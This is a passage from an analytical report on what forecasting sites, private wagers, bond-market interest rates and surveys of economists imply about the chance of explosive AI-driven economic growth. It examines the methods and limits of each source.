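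Who takes part may matter more than how the site scores their forecasts. People who spend their spare time on questions about AI and growth probably take the possibility of transformative AI more seriously than most. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that forecasters in a 2022 tournament similarly complained that Metaculus was too optimistic about the speed of AI progress. Hadshar also notes that there is little evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. A good record on elections or next year's inflation is therefore only limited evidence that forecasts of output in 2050 will be accurate.

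### Small crowds and play money

Most growth questions have fewer than 100 forecasters, and the predictions can shift a lot when a few people join or change their minds. In December 2024, Metaculus's community prediction for a four-year doubling before 2050 was 34%, based on 91 forecasters. Ten months later it was 43%, based on 92. One new forecast with ordinary weight would rarely move a median that far, so earlier forecasters had probably revised their forecasts too. The middle half of the forecasts in December 2024 ranged from 5% to 50%, so the 34% figure did not reflect a consensus.

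The extremes of a distribution are less stable than its middle. In February 2025, with 46 forecasters on Metaculus, the upper quartile for the highest growth rate this century was 76%. By August 2026, with 52 forecasters, the upper quartile had fallen to 29%, while the median had barely moved, from 11.5% to 11.3%. The upper part of the distribution is what matters for explosive growth, so anyone who used this question would have reached quite different conclusions at the two dates.

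Manifold's traders also have to tie up mana. At a price of 25% in mid-2025, a trader who was certain there would be no year of 30% growth before 2035 could buy a "no" share for 0.75 mana and collect one mana about nine and a half years later, a return of 3% a year. A trader who put the chance at 15% would expect only 1.3% a year, and the same mana could earn more in a question that resolves next month. On a Manifold question about China's economy overtaking America's, one trader said they weren't betting more because Manifold had stopped lending mana against open positions and a 15% return wasn't worth the wait until 2030.

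The cost of waiting falls mostly on traders who think an event is unlikely, because a "no" share at this price costs three times as much as a "yes" share. Low prices for distant events are therefore likely to be too high. For example, Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* asks about output rising more than a hundredfold in a year. Its 14 traders priced this at 3% for before 2027, 14% for before 2035 and 35% for before 2100. Growth of 30% in a year before 2027 was also priced at 3%. A price that low may only mean that nobody found it worth buying "no" at 97%.

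Traders sometimes leave prices inconsistent. In February 2026, Manifold's price for world GDP rising or falling by at least 10% in some year was 63% for a 15-year period and 62% for a 20-year one. If both periods start at the same time, the longer one should be at least as likely to contain such a year. The amounts at stake are also small. Traders had exchanged about 1,300 mana on the question about a 30% year before 2043, little more than the 1,000 the site offers a new user.

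Real money alone doesn't solve the problem. Polymarket, a real-money betting market, has a question on whether world growth in 2026 will be 3.0%. Orrery's page tracking the price, *Will world GDP growth be 3.0% in 2026?*, showed only about $3,400 in open orders and $40 traded in a day. That question is due to settle within weeks of the end of the year. A market that ran until 2050 would also have to compete with ordinary investments, whose returns over 25 years are much larger than the profit from correcting a price by a few points.

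The organisers of the 2022 tournament used "reciprocal scoring" to try to avoid waiting for questions to resolve. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say about the same question. The organisers can pay for this accuracy as soon as both groups have answered, but they can't penalise a mistake that both groups share.

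## Wagers and interest rates

In at least four private wagers on very fast growth, two people have agreed on the wording, staked money and published the terms under their own names. Bond markets involve far more money, and some economists argue that long-term interest rates also contain a forecast of growth.

### The four wagers

Matthew Barnett made two of the wagers in mid-2023, first against Ted Sanders and then against Bryan Caplan, and Caplan published the terms of both. Caplan set out a third in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. The fourth and largest dates from August 2026, when Benjamin Moll proposed on the social network X that they bet, and William MacAskill replied with terms the same day.

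| Wager | The side expecting upheaval wins if | Deadline | That side risks | The other side risks | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett v. Sanders | World output or world primary energy use exceeds 130% of its earlier annual peak | 1 January 2043 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 20% |
| Barnett v. Caplan | World output exceeds 130% of its earlier annual peak | 1 January 2043 | $500 | $2,000 | 20% |
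| Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 16.7% |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | US output per person is at least 15% above its earlier peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

The break-even probability is the one at which neither side expects to gain. If a bettor loses L when wrong and collects W when right, it is the value of p that solves

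p × W = (1 − p) × L, so p = L / (L + W)

For Barnett and Caplan this is 500 / 2,500, or 20%, and for Karnofsky and Caplan it is 1,000 / 6,000, or 16.7%. The 2026 wager consists of three bets at the same odds. MacAskill risks $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each risk $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

These wagers have similar odds but cover very different events. Output quadruples in 20 years if it grows by 7.2% a year, so Karnofsky could win without a single year of explosive growth. At the recent average of 3.4%, output would only about double. He could also lose while Barnett won, because one year of 30% growth and 19 years at the recent average would leave output at about two and a half times its starting level. Karnofsky believes that his side would have lost over every past 20-year period. The 2026 wager has a lower threshold than Barnett's,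 but it leaves about seven years to reach it and counts only US growth.

Barnett relies on the same argument as Davidson, that AI workers can multiply much faster than human ones. Caplan expects bottlenecks to prevent this, especially political ones such as building permits that take a decade to obtain. He asks how output could "more than double in a year" under such rules, but the wager requires only 30% growth. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* also supports Moll's side and treats the wager as a genuine disagreement.

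### What the stakes show about belief

Barnett and Sanders bet at odds of four to one, which showed that Barnett thought the event more than 20% likely and Sanders thought it less than 20% likely. Neither stated a probability. Sanders had co-written *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which argues that such AI depends on many uncertain steps all succeeding. At a probability of 1%, the wager is worth $950 to him on average (0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $4,000). At 19% it would still be worth $50, so he could have accepted the same terms with either belief.

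Even these bounds assume that a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whoever wins. A person who has become much richer has less use for another dollar. If a dollar in the fast-growth world is worth only a fraction v of a dollar in the ordinary world, the break-even probability becomes

p = L / (L + v × W)

If fast growth made both bettors twice as rich and halved the value of a dollar to them, the break-even probability in Barnett's wager with Caplan would be 500 / (500 + 1,000), or 33%. Barnett would need to be more confident than the odds imply, and Caplan could accept while thinking the event 30% likely, because he would lose money only when he could easily spare it.

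Barnett and his opponents corrected for this by tying the stakes to share prices. The loser pays the value at settlement of a 2023 investment in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Caplan explained that a fixed $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett were right. If the index doubles relative to its ordinary path while the value of a dollar halves, the break-even probability returns to 20%. The correction fails if share prices don't keep pace with output.

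Karnofsky's wager and the 2026 one adjust the stakes for consumer prices, which preserves what the money can buy but doesn't account for the winner being richer. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. The charity wouldn't necessarily need money less as MacAskill grew richer, though it might if other donors did too.

Survivors of a disaster that halved world output might value $5,000 far more than they do today, or they might find nothing to spend it on. The stakes in Karnofsky's wager are void if he or Caplan dies or becomes incapacitated before it resolves, although a backup judge would still name a winner. If the stakes were void in half of the futures in which Karnofsky was right, his break-even probability would rise from 16.7% to 28.6%. Nobody could collect after human extinction, so such a wager is almost no evidence of how likely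 the bettors think extinction is.

People also bet for publicity, or to commit themselves publicly to a position. Sums of $500 or $1,000 are small enough for such motives to matter, while Ho's $200,000 is harder to explain that way. The 2026 wager requires no deposit, so the parties can invest their money elsewhere until it resolves. This removes the cost of waiting that distorts prices on Manifold, but each party has to trust the others to pay.

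### Clauses that guard against disputes

All the growth thresholds except Karnofsky's measure growth from an earlier peak. The terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* compare each quarter with the highest quarter at least a year earlier. Using quarters makes a sudden acceleration easier to detect. If output per person stays flat for a year and then grows by 4% in each of the next four quarters, the last quarter is 17% above the old peak and the fast-growth side wins. Average output for that calendar year would be only about 10% higher than the year before.

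A clause that MacAskill posted during the negotiations restricts the population count to humans. Without this clause, the side betting on fast growth could lose even if the growth it predicted occurred. If statisticians counted AI systems as residents, and there were as many of them as people, measured output per person would halve.

The timing of settlement slightly favours the fast-growth side. It wins as soon as any official release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen the wager, so a first estimate of 16% would settle it even if statisticians later lowered the figure to 14%. For results between 14.5% and 15.5%, however, the parties wait for the third official estimate. If no quarter has qualified, the other side wins when the first estimate for the end of 2033 appears, probably in early 2034.

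Karnofsky and Caplan relied on judgment instead. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed either threshold "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics might leave out, such as things AI systems build in space for their own purposes. This covers Korinek's worry that an AI economy could boom while the output people buy stagnates. Sanders and Barnett's clause on energy partly covers that case too, because machines that add little to measured output would still need power.

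Somebody has to apply a conceptual standard, and here the judge is Caplan, who acknowledges that he will be judging his own case. The word "plausible" helps Karnofsky, who needs only a reasonable argument that output crossed the threshold. But he depends on Caplan's honesty and on his own reading of the word, in 2020s terms, still being accepted two decades later. Barnett's wager with Caplan has an exact threshold, but the published terms name neither a data source nor a judge. If two institutions' figures fell on either side of 30%, the terms would not settle which to use.

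### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Money is worth less to people when they are richer, which is a problem for bettors and also the basis of an argument about bond markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected explosive growth, they would demand much higher real interest rates (rates minus inflation). People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, which pushes rates up.

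Economists call the relationship the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. ρ covers impatience and the chance of dying before the loan is repaid, and θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. When θ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them.

If consumption grows by 30% in a year, an extra dollar next year is worth 1/1.3, or 77%, as much as one now. A lender would want about 30% interest to make up for that, plus perhaps 1% for impatience. The rule gives a real rate of 31%, compared with 3% when growth is 2%.

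The risk of extinction also raises interest rates, through ρ. If there were an even chance that nobody would be alive next year, a lender would have to receive $20 for every $10 lent to break even. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer interest rates to share prices as an indicator, since share prices could move either way. Rapid growth would raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which reduce what investors will pay for those profits, and extinction would make shares worthless.

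At the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. To see what AI forecasts would imply for this rate, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth rises permanently to 30% and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. The model gives a 30-year rate of 2.8% without AI and 5.9% with Cotra's 2022 probabilities for its arrival.

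| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 probabilities) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

They concluded that investors gave very little probability to transformative AI within ten years and no great probability to it within 30 to 50. The first conclusion is much firmer. Real rates in their data never exceeded 5%, so a rise of 6.5 points would be unmistakable, but a one-point move could easily come from ordinary economic news. Investors who agreed with the 20% odds in Barnett's wagers could have been setting prices in 2023 without a noticeable effect on rates.

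Historical evidence supports the direction of the effect. Real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada were higher before decades of faster growth, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries show a similar pattern. But many of these observations overlap, and none comes from an economy growing near 30% a year.

### Objections to the argument

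Uncertainty can cancel much of the effect. Savers care most about futures in which they are poor, because an extra dollar helps them most there. If growth follows a standard bell-shaped distribution in logarithms, the rule becomes

r = ρ + θ × g − ½ × θ² × V

where V is the variance of growth. With θ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 7% adds five points to the rate. A standard deviation of 30 percentage points would take away four and a half of them.

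Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, reach a similar result from company spending. They estimate how productive AI must become to justify the investments of five large technology firms. Those investments rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. Their model implies expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Rates can therefore stay low even when investors expect a great deal from AI, provided they are very unsure of it. Low rates are much harder to explain if investors are nearly certain of 30% growth, because there is then little uncertainty to offset the upward effect of expected growth on rates.

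Nicholas Decker raises a different objection in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). He argues that growth also brings better products and entirely new ones. If a dollar in 2050 could buy something as valuable as extra years of healthy life, people would want to save for it, and interest rates might fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. The objection weakens only half of their argument, because extinction risk would still raise rates.

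The gains from AI might also go mainly to people who don't set the price of safe bonds. Caleb Maresca modelled this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe rate falls to near zero, while the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Chow and colleagues had answered an earlier form of the objection by noting that the rich have more influence in markets, and that growth of 30% could hardly leave most people behind. They and Maresca disagree about which households buy the bonds. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that wealth determines who controls AI labour. In that model, real rates settle at around 35% once the AI has arrived and growth is 30%.

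Investors might be wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin accepts that financial markets and Manifold both price distant events less well because traders have to wait for their money. But a trader betting on higher interest rates can profit as soon as other investors change their minds, unless an AI kills everyone first. If rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding long-dated bonds could lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would profit.

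### Tests from 2025 and 2026

If the theory is right, news of faster AI progress should raise long-term interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that they fell after model releases. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. A revision from July 2026 covers releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

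Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain this by measuring the changes around thousands of sets of random dates. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, the result would arise by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. Over 30 days the figure was 13%, which is weak evidence. The falls were concentrated around the 17 dates when Metaculus users moved their forecast for general AI earlier.

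A simple version of the theory implies that each release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or boundless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Either effect would be a strange response to evidence of faster progress.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, points out that the changes are large when added together. The releases of 2023 and 2024 alone would have cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome by three percentage points. Unless other news kept raising that chance between releases, it would have had to start at 3% or more, and 3% a year amounts to a 60% chance over 30 years. Few people who study bond markets would say that investors believed this in 2022.

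Björkegren then added models whose weights anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He found that it made no meaningful difference whether forecasts for general AI had moved earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. With so few releases, many only weeks apart, either pattern could disappear as more data arrive.

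Falling yields might reflect optimism about growth. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that faster growth makes US government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with output while most spending doesn't. By its estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. Investors would then accept a lower yield on it. The calculation covers increases of up to one percentage point, so it doesn't show whether yields would rise or fall at 30% growth.

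In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. That is 1.15 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022, about the rise that, in his model, corresponds to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Halperin attributes most of the increase since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation. He thinks rates can provide evidence against near-term growth of 10% or 30%, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect from them.

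AI can also raise interest rates through borrowing, regardless of what households expect to earn. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that real borrowing costs had reached their highest in more than a decade across major economies, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) blames government deficits instead, because long-term US yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. Yields had dropped during October's sell-off, according to *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (MarketWatch, 2026), but nervous investors were then moving money from shares into government bonds, which would lower yields even if nobody had changed their forecast of long-run growth.

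## Surveys of economists

Surveys measure expectations about AI more directly than bond yields do. In the most detailed survey on growth, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how fast the American economy will grow. Open Philanthropy paid for the work, and Basil Halperin, who helped develop the argument about interest rates, is one of the 15 authors.

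### Who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed it. They kept 69 economists and 52 AI experts after checking that respondents met the criteria for their group. Of the AI experts, 27 work at AI companies and 25 study AI policy. Response rates were higher in the other groups, with 38 of 54 superforecasters and 401 of 1,395 members of the public taking part.

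Experts spent an average of eight hours on the survey and earned $100 an hour. Extra prizes went to the written explanations with the best reasoning, because nobody can score the forecasts for accuracy until 2030 at the earliest.

Only 26% of the economists who answered had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of those invited, and 35% worked in North America, compared with 55%. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups to correct for this. The reweighting did not change the economists' main forecast, but it lowered their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s, if AI advances rapidly, from 4.0% to 3.5%. It also gave one economist's answers about 6% of the total weight, four times an equal share.

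Weighting by experience and continent can't correct for every difference between the 3% of people who accepted the eight-hour task and those who didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the respondents as "leading economists". Only two of them came from the pool of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, and 63% had never published in any of the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 44% of those invited.

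### Three scenarios and a question about growth

Respondents first considered three descriptions of what AI can do at the end of 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days; robotaxis drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
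| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in days to months | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The percentages are each group's average estimate of the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose that scenario as the best match. AI counts as having an ability only if it is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional earned in 2025. The scenarios describe what AI can do rather than how widely it is used, so regulation or slow adoption could keep AI out of most workplaces even in the rapid scenario.

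The growth question asks for the "annualized change, in percent" in the real GDP of the United States. It covers two periods, from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030 and from the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. For the second period, the answer is

(real GDP in 2050 / real GDP in 2045)^(1/5) − 1

The figures that will settle the question come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis through FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The question concerns total US output, not output per person or world output.

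Respondents gave a median for each scenario and an unconditional median that took all the scenarios into account. For the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast, they also gave a 10th and a 90th percentile. A 90th percentile of 7% means the respondent sees a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%. Anyone who thought human economic activity might cease could enter −100%.

### Modest growth even with very capable AI

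The table gives each group's median forecast for annual growth, followed by the medians of its members' 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (1.2 to 4.4) | 3.7% (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
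| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% (1.0 to 3.9) | 3.5% (2.0 to 6.0) | 3.0% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

American output grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, so the economists expect almost no change. They are still more optimistic than most official and private forecasters. Of nine other forecasts for 2025–29, eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%. The two available for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

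The 3.5% growth that economists forecast under rapid progress would be high for the United States but not unprecedented, since output grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. Karger and colleagues point out that no group's forecast comes near the 30% in Davidson's report, even for a world where AI surpasses people at most tasks. This is partly because economists expect fewer people to work. In this scenario, they forecast that the share of adults in the labour force will fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, while output per hour grows by 4.0% a year.

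A minority of respondents expect much higher growth than the group medians. Under rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts gave a median forecast of 10% or higher for the late 2040s, and a quarter of the economists gave 4.5% or higher.

### The chance of growth above 10%

Karger and colleagues also estimated the probability each group gives to different growth rates. They fitted a normal distribution to each respondent's three percentiles and averaged the distributions. The results include the following probabilities that growth averages more than 10% a year.

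| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The survey can't measure the chance that economists assign to explosive growth, so it doesn't show that they put it below 1%. One problem is that the survey uses five-year averages. If output grows by 30% in one year and 3.5% in each of the other four, the average is only 8.3%, so a year of explosive growth wouldn't count as growth above 10%.

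The percentiles can also hide a belief that very fast growth is possible. Suppose that an economist gives an 8% chance to growth of 30% and otherwise expects about 3%. That economist's 90th percentile would still be ordinary growth, because the fast growth lies above it. The bell curve then gives fast growth a probability based on the curve's assumed shape, which no respondent stated. For the median economist's answers under rapid progress, it puts the chance of average growth above 30% at about 10⁻²².

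The fitted curves are also inconsistent with one another. Superforecasters give rapid progress a 12.6% chance, and growth above 10% a 5.6% chance if rapid progress happens. Their unconditional probability of such growth should therefore be at least 0.7%, but it is 0.4%. The AI experts' figures have the same problem. The curves can also overstate the chance of fast growth. Some respondents entered −100% as their 10th percentile to represent human extinction, and a symmetrical curve stretched to fit that answer can put probability on very fast growth that the respondent never expected.

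Karger and colleagues then capped the pooled distributions at 10% to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the measures of spread. Some experts had forecast growth well above the cap, but after capping, a forecast of 40% counts the same as one of 11%.

The choice of dates may matter most. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, almost a year after the first growth period closes, and the second period opens 14 years later. Respondents therefore gave no forecast for 2030 to 2045, when a boom caused by such AI would be most likely to begin. One economist explained that growth should be highest while firms are adopting AI and should slow once most have done so. If adoption finished by 2045, growth in the late 2040s could look ordinary even after a decade of very fast growth. Another economist expected AI to reach the same level by 2050 in all three scenarios, which would also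 shrink the differences between the forecasts.

The survey's estimates of the future size of the economy have the same gap. Karger and colleagues calculate that American output would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 under rapid progress, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. They assume that growth changes in a straight line between the two forecast periods, which rules out a boom in between.

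### Why the economists expect so little change

The most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly. Economists pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. One wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others expected trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration and climate change to offset some of the gains, or noted that power stations, chip supplies and data centres take years to expand. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

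Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, since a delay of 15 to 20 years would put much of the benefit in that period. The lack of a precedent can justify giving any forecast of explosive growth a low starting probability, but it doesn't address the argument that AI could remove the limits that held back growth in the past.

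The presentation of the questions may have encouraged caution. The forecasting page displayed a chart of past growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest respondents may have relied on it too heavily. Respondents also saw an earlier group's average forecast for the three scenarios, which put the probability of rapid progress at 22.3%. Before publication, Karger and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters to review answers that looked inconsistent or extreme, including growth above 30%, but let them keep any answer they believed. These checks, and the removal of forecasts that remained inconsistent, lowered the superforecasters' median for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.5% to 4.0%.

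Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to speed up science. Some added that American GDP might stop being a useful measure, for example if much of the new activity took place in space. The economists' written answers varied widely. One thought natural resources, politics and how much people can consume would limit growth to around 20% a year. The economist who cited the slow spread of electricity also put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more, and gave 20% growth as the best case.

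### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, an economist who expects 2% growth and an engineer who expects 20% would mostly agree if they pictured the same AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts.

| Source of variance in the economists' forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
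|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If Cunningham were right, disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities should account for more variance than disagreement about growth within them. The survey paper gives an invented example of this pattern. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect growth of 2% to 2.4% otherwise. Disagreement about probabilities then accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about growth within scenarios for 3%. Among the economists surveyed, disagreement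 about growth within scenarios is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about probabilities. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI.

The result is less striking than it looks, because the two kinds of disagreement are connected. The last row of the table equals

D² × Var(p)

where D is the difference in expected growth between the rapid scenario and the other two, and Var(p) is the variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress. Their forecasts for 2025–29 imply a D of only about one percentage point. When people think rapid progress would barely change growth, their disagreement about its probability hardly affects their growth forecasts. With a D of 20 points, the same disagreement about probabilities would produce more variance than all four rows now contain.

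Much of the disagreement about growth within scenarios also has little to do with highly capable AI. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. Of the 16.1% for 2025–29, 10.5 points come from the merged scenario and 5.6 from the rapid one. Economists may disagree about growth under slow or moderate progress because they have different views on immigration or government debt. Merging the scenarios also means that some disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate is counted as disagreement about economics, though a rough calculation suggests that this accounts for only one or two points.

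A simpler comparison supports Karger and colleagues better. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median unconditional forecast of 3.0% for the late 2040s, only slightly above the 2.5% forecast by the rest. When all the economists assumed rapid progress, their median rose only to 3.5%, far below what Davidson or Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible for AI that can replace most workers.

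Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people can read the same scenario differently. The rapid scenario combines software, science and robots, and respondents who departed from its description usually imagined better software and weaker robots. They may forecast low growth because physical work remains a bottleneck, so their forecasts partly reflect beliefs about what AI can do. The survey may also have missed the people with the most extreme expectations. The survey is therefore good evidence about these economists but weaker evidence about their disagreement with AI companies, which was part of what Cunningham wanted to explain.

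### The Clark Center polls

Older polls asked economists to vote on statements instead of giving numbers. The Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks panels of prominent economists whether they agree with a short statement and how confident they are. One statement in its poll *AI and Productivity Growth* is that the use of AI during the coming decade will cause a "substantial increase" in the growth rate of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the two decades after that. Another is that AI's effect on growth will be substantially bigger than the internet's has been over the past two decades.

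Acemoglu voted "uncertain" on the first statement, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. Franklin Allen of Imperial College London did the same, with a confidence of 5, when the Kent Clark Center put both statements to its European panel. The Center's *ai and growth* includes a version with a nearer date, which says that AI will substantially raise growth within the next ten years. Acemoglu commented that this would require applications that don't exist yet, and that complex organisations would need time to adopt them. Karger and colleagues summarise the Center's results as broad agreement that AI will raise productivity and widespread uncertainty about how much.

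These votes can't be turned into a probability of explosive growth. None of the statements defines "substantial", and most economists would use the word for a rise from 2% to 3%, so someone who expects 3% growth and someone who expects 30% would both vote "agree". An "uncertain" vote could mean even odds of a small rise or a small chance of an enormous one. Karger and colleagues asked for numbers partly to avoid this problem, and their survey gives a rough measure of how many economists expect a clear acceleration. Assuming rapid progress, 23% of the economists, after weighting, forecast growth of at least 5% a year for 2025–29, compared with 36% of the AI experts.

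### Published estimates of AI's effect

Besides answering surveys, economists have calculated AI's effect on growth. Cunningham lists 14 estimates published between 2023 and 2025. Two are the GATE model and Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which AI eventually does every task. Most of the others concern AI with limited abilities. They include Acemoglu's estimate, one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and one by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Others come from economists at Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the IMF, the European Central Bank, the Bank for International Settlements and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

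| Estimate | Percentage points added to annual growth | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | US total factor productivity |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 0.15 | US productivity and output, to 2035 |
| IMF (2025) | 0.2 | European productivity, over five years |
| European Central Bank (2025) | 0.3 | Euro-area total factor productivity |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | US total factor productivity |
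| OECD (2025) | 0.4–1.3 | Output per hour in countries such as the US and UK |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.7–1.3 | Productivity |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | US output per worker, after wide adoption |
| Bank for International Settlements (2024) | 2.5 | Output |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | Productivity and output |

Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and equipment. It usually rises more slowly than output per worker, because better technology also leads firms to buy more equipment. Aghion and Bunel multiply growth in total factor productivity by about 1.5 to get growth in output per worker, so some of the differences in the table come from the choice of measure.

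Several of the estimates use Acemoglu's method. It multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of all costs

Acemoglu's inputs, with labour's share at roughly 57%, give a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. Economists at the IMF applied much the same inputs to Europe. Aghion and Bunel read the evidence on each input differently and got 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's annual rate. They also estimated that AI would add 0.8 points a year if its boost matched that of computers and the internet, and 1.3 if it matched that of electricity in the 1920s.

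The OECD's economists added effects that spread between industries. Cheaper legal work or software lowers costs for the firms that buy it, which increases the total gain. But industries that AI barely improves come to make up a larger share of the economy, which reduces the gain.

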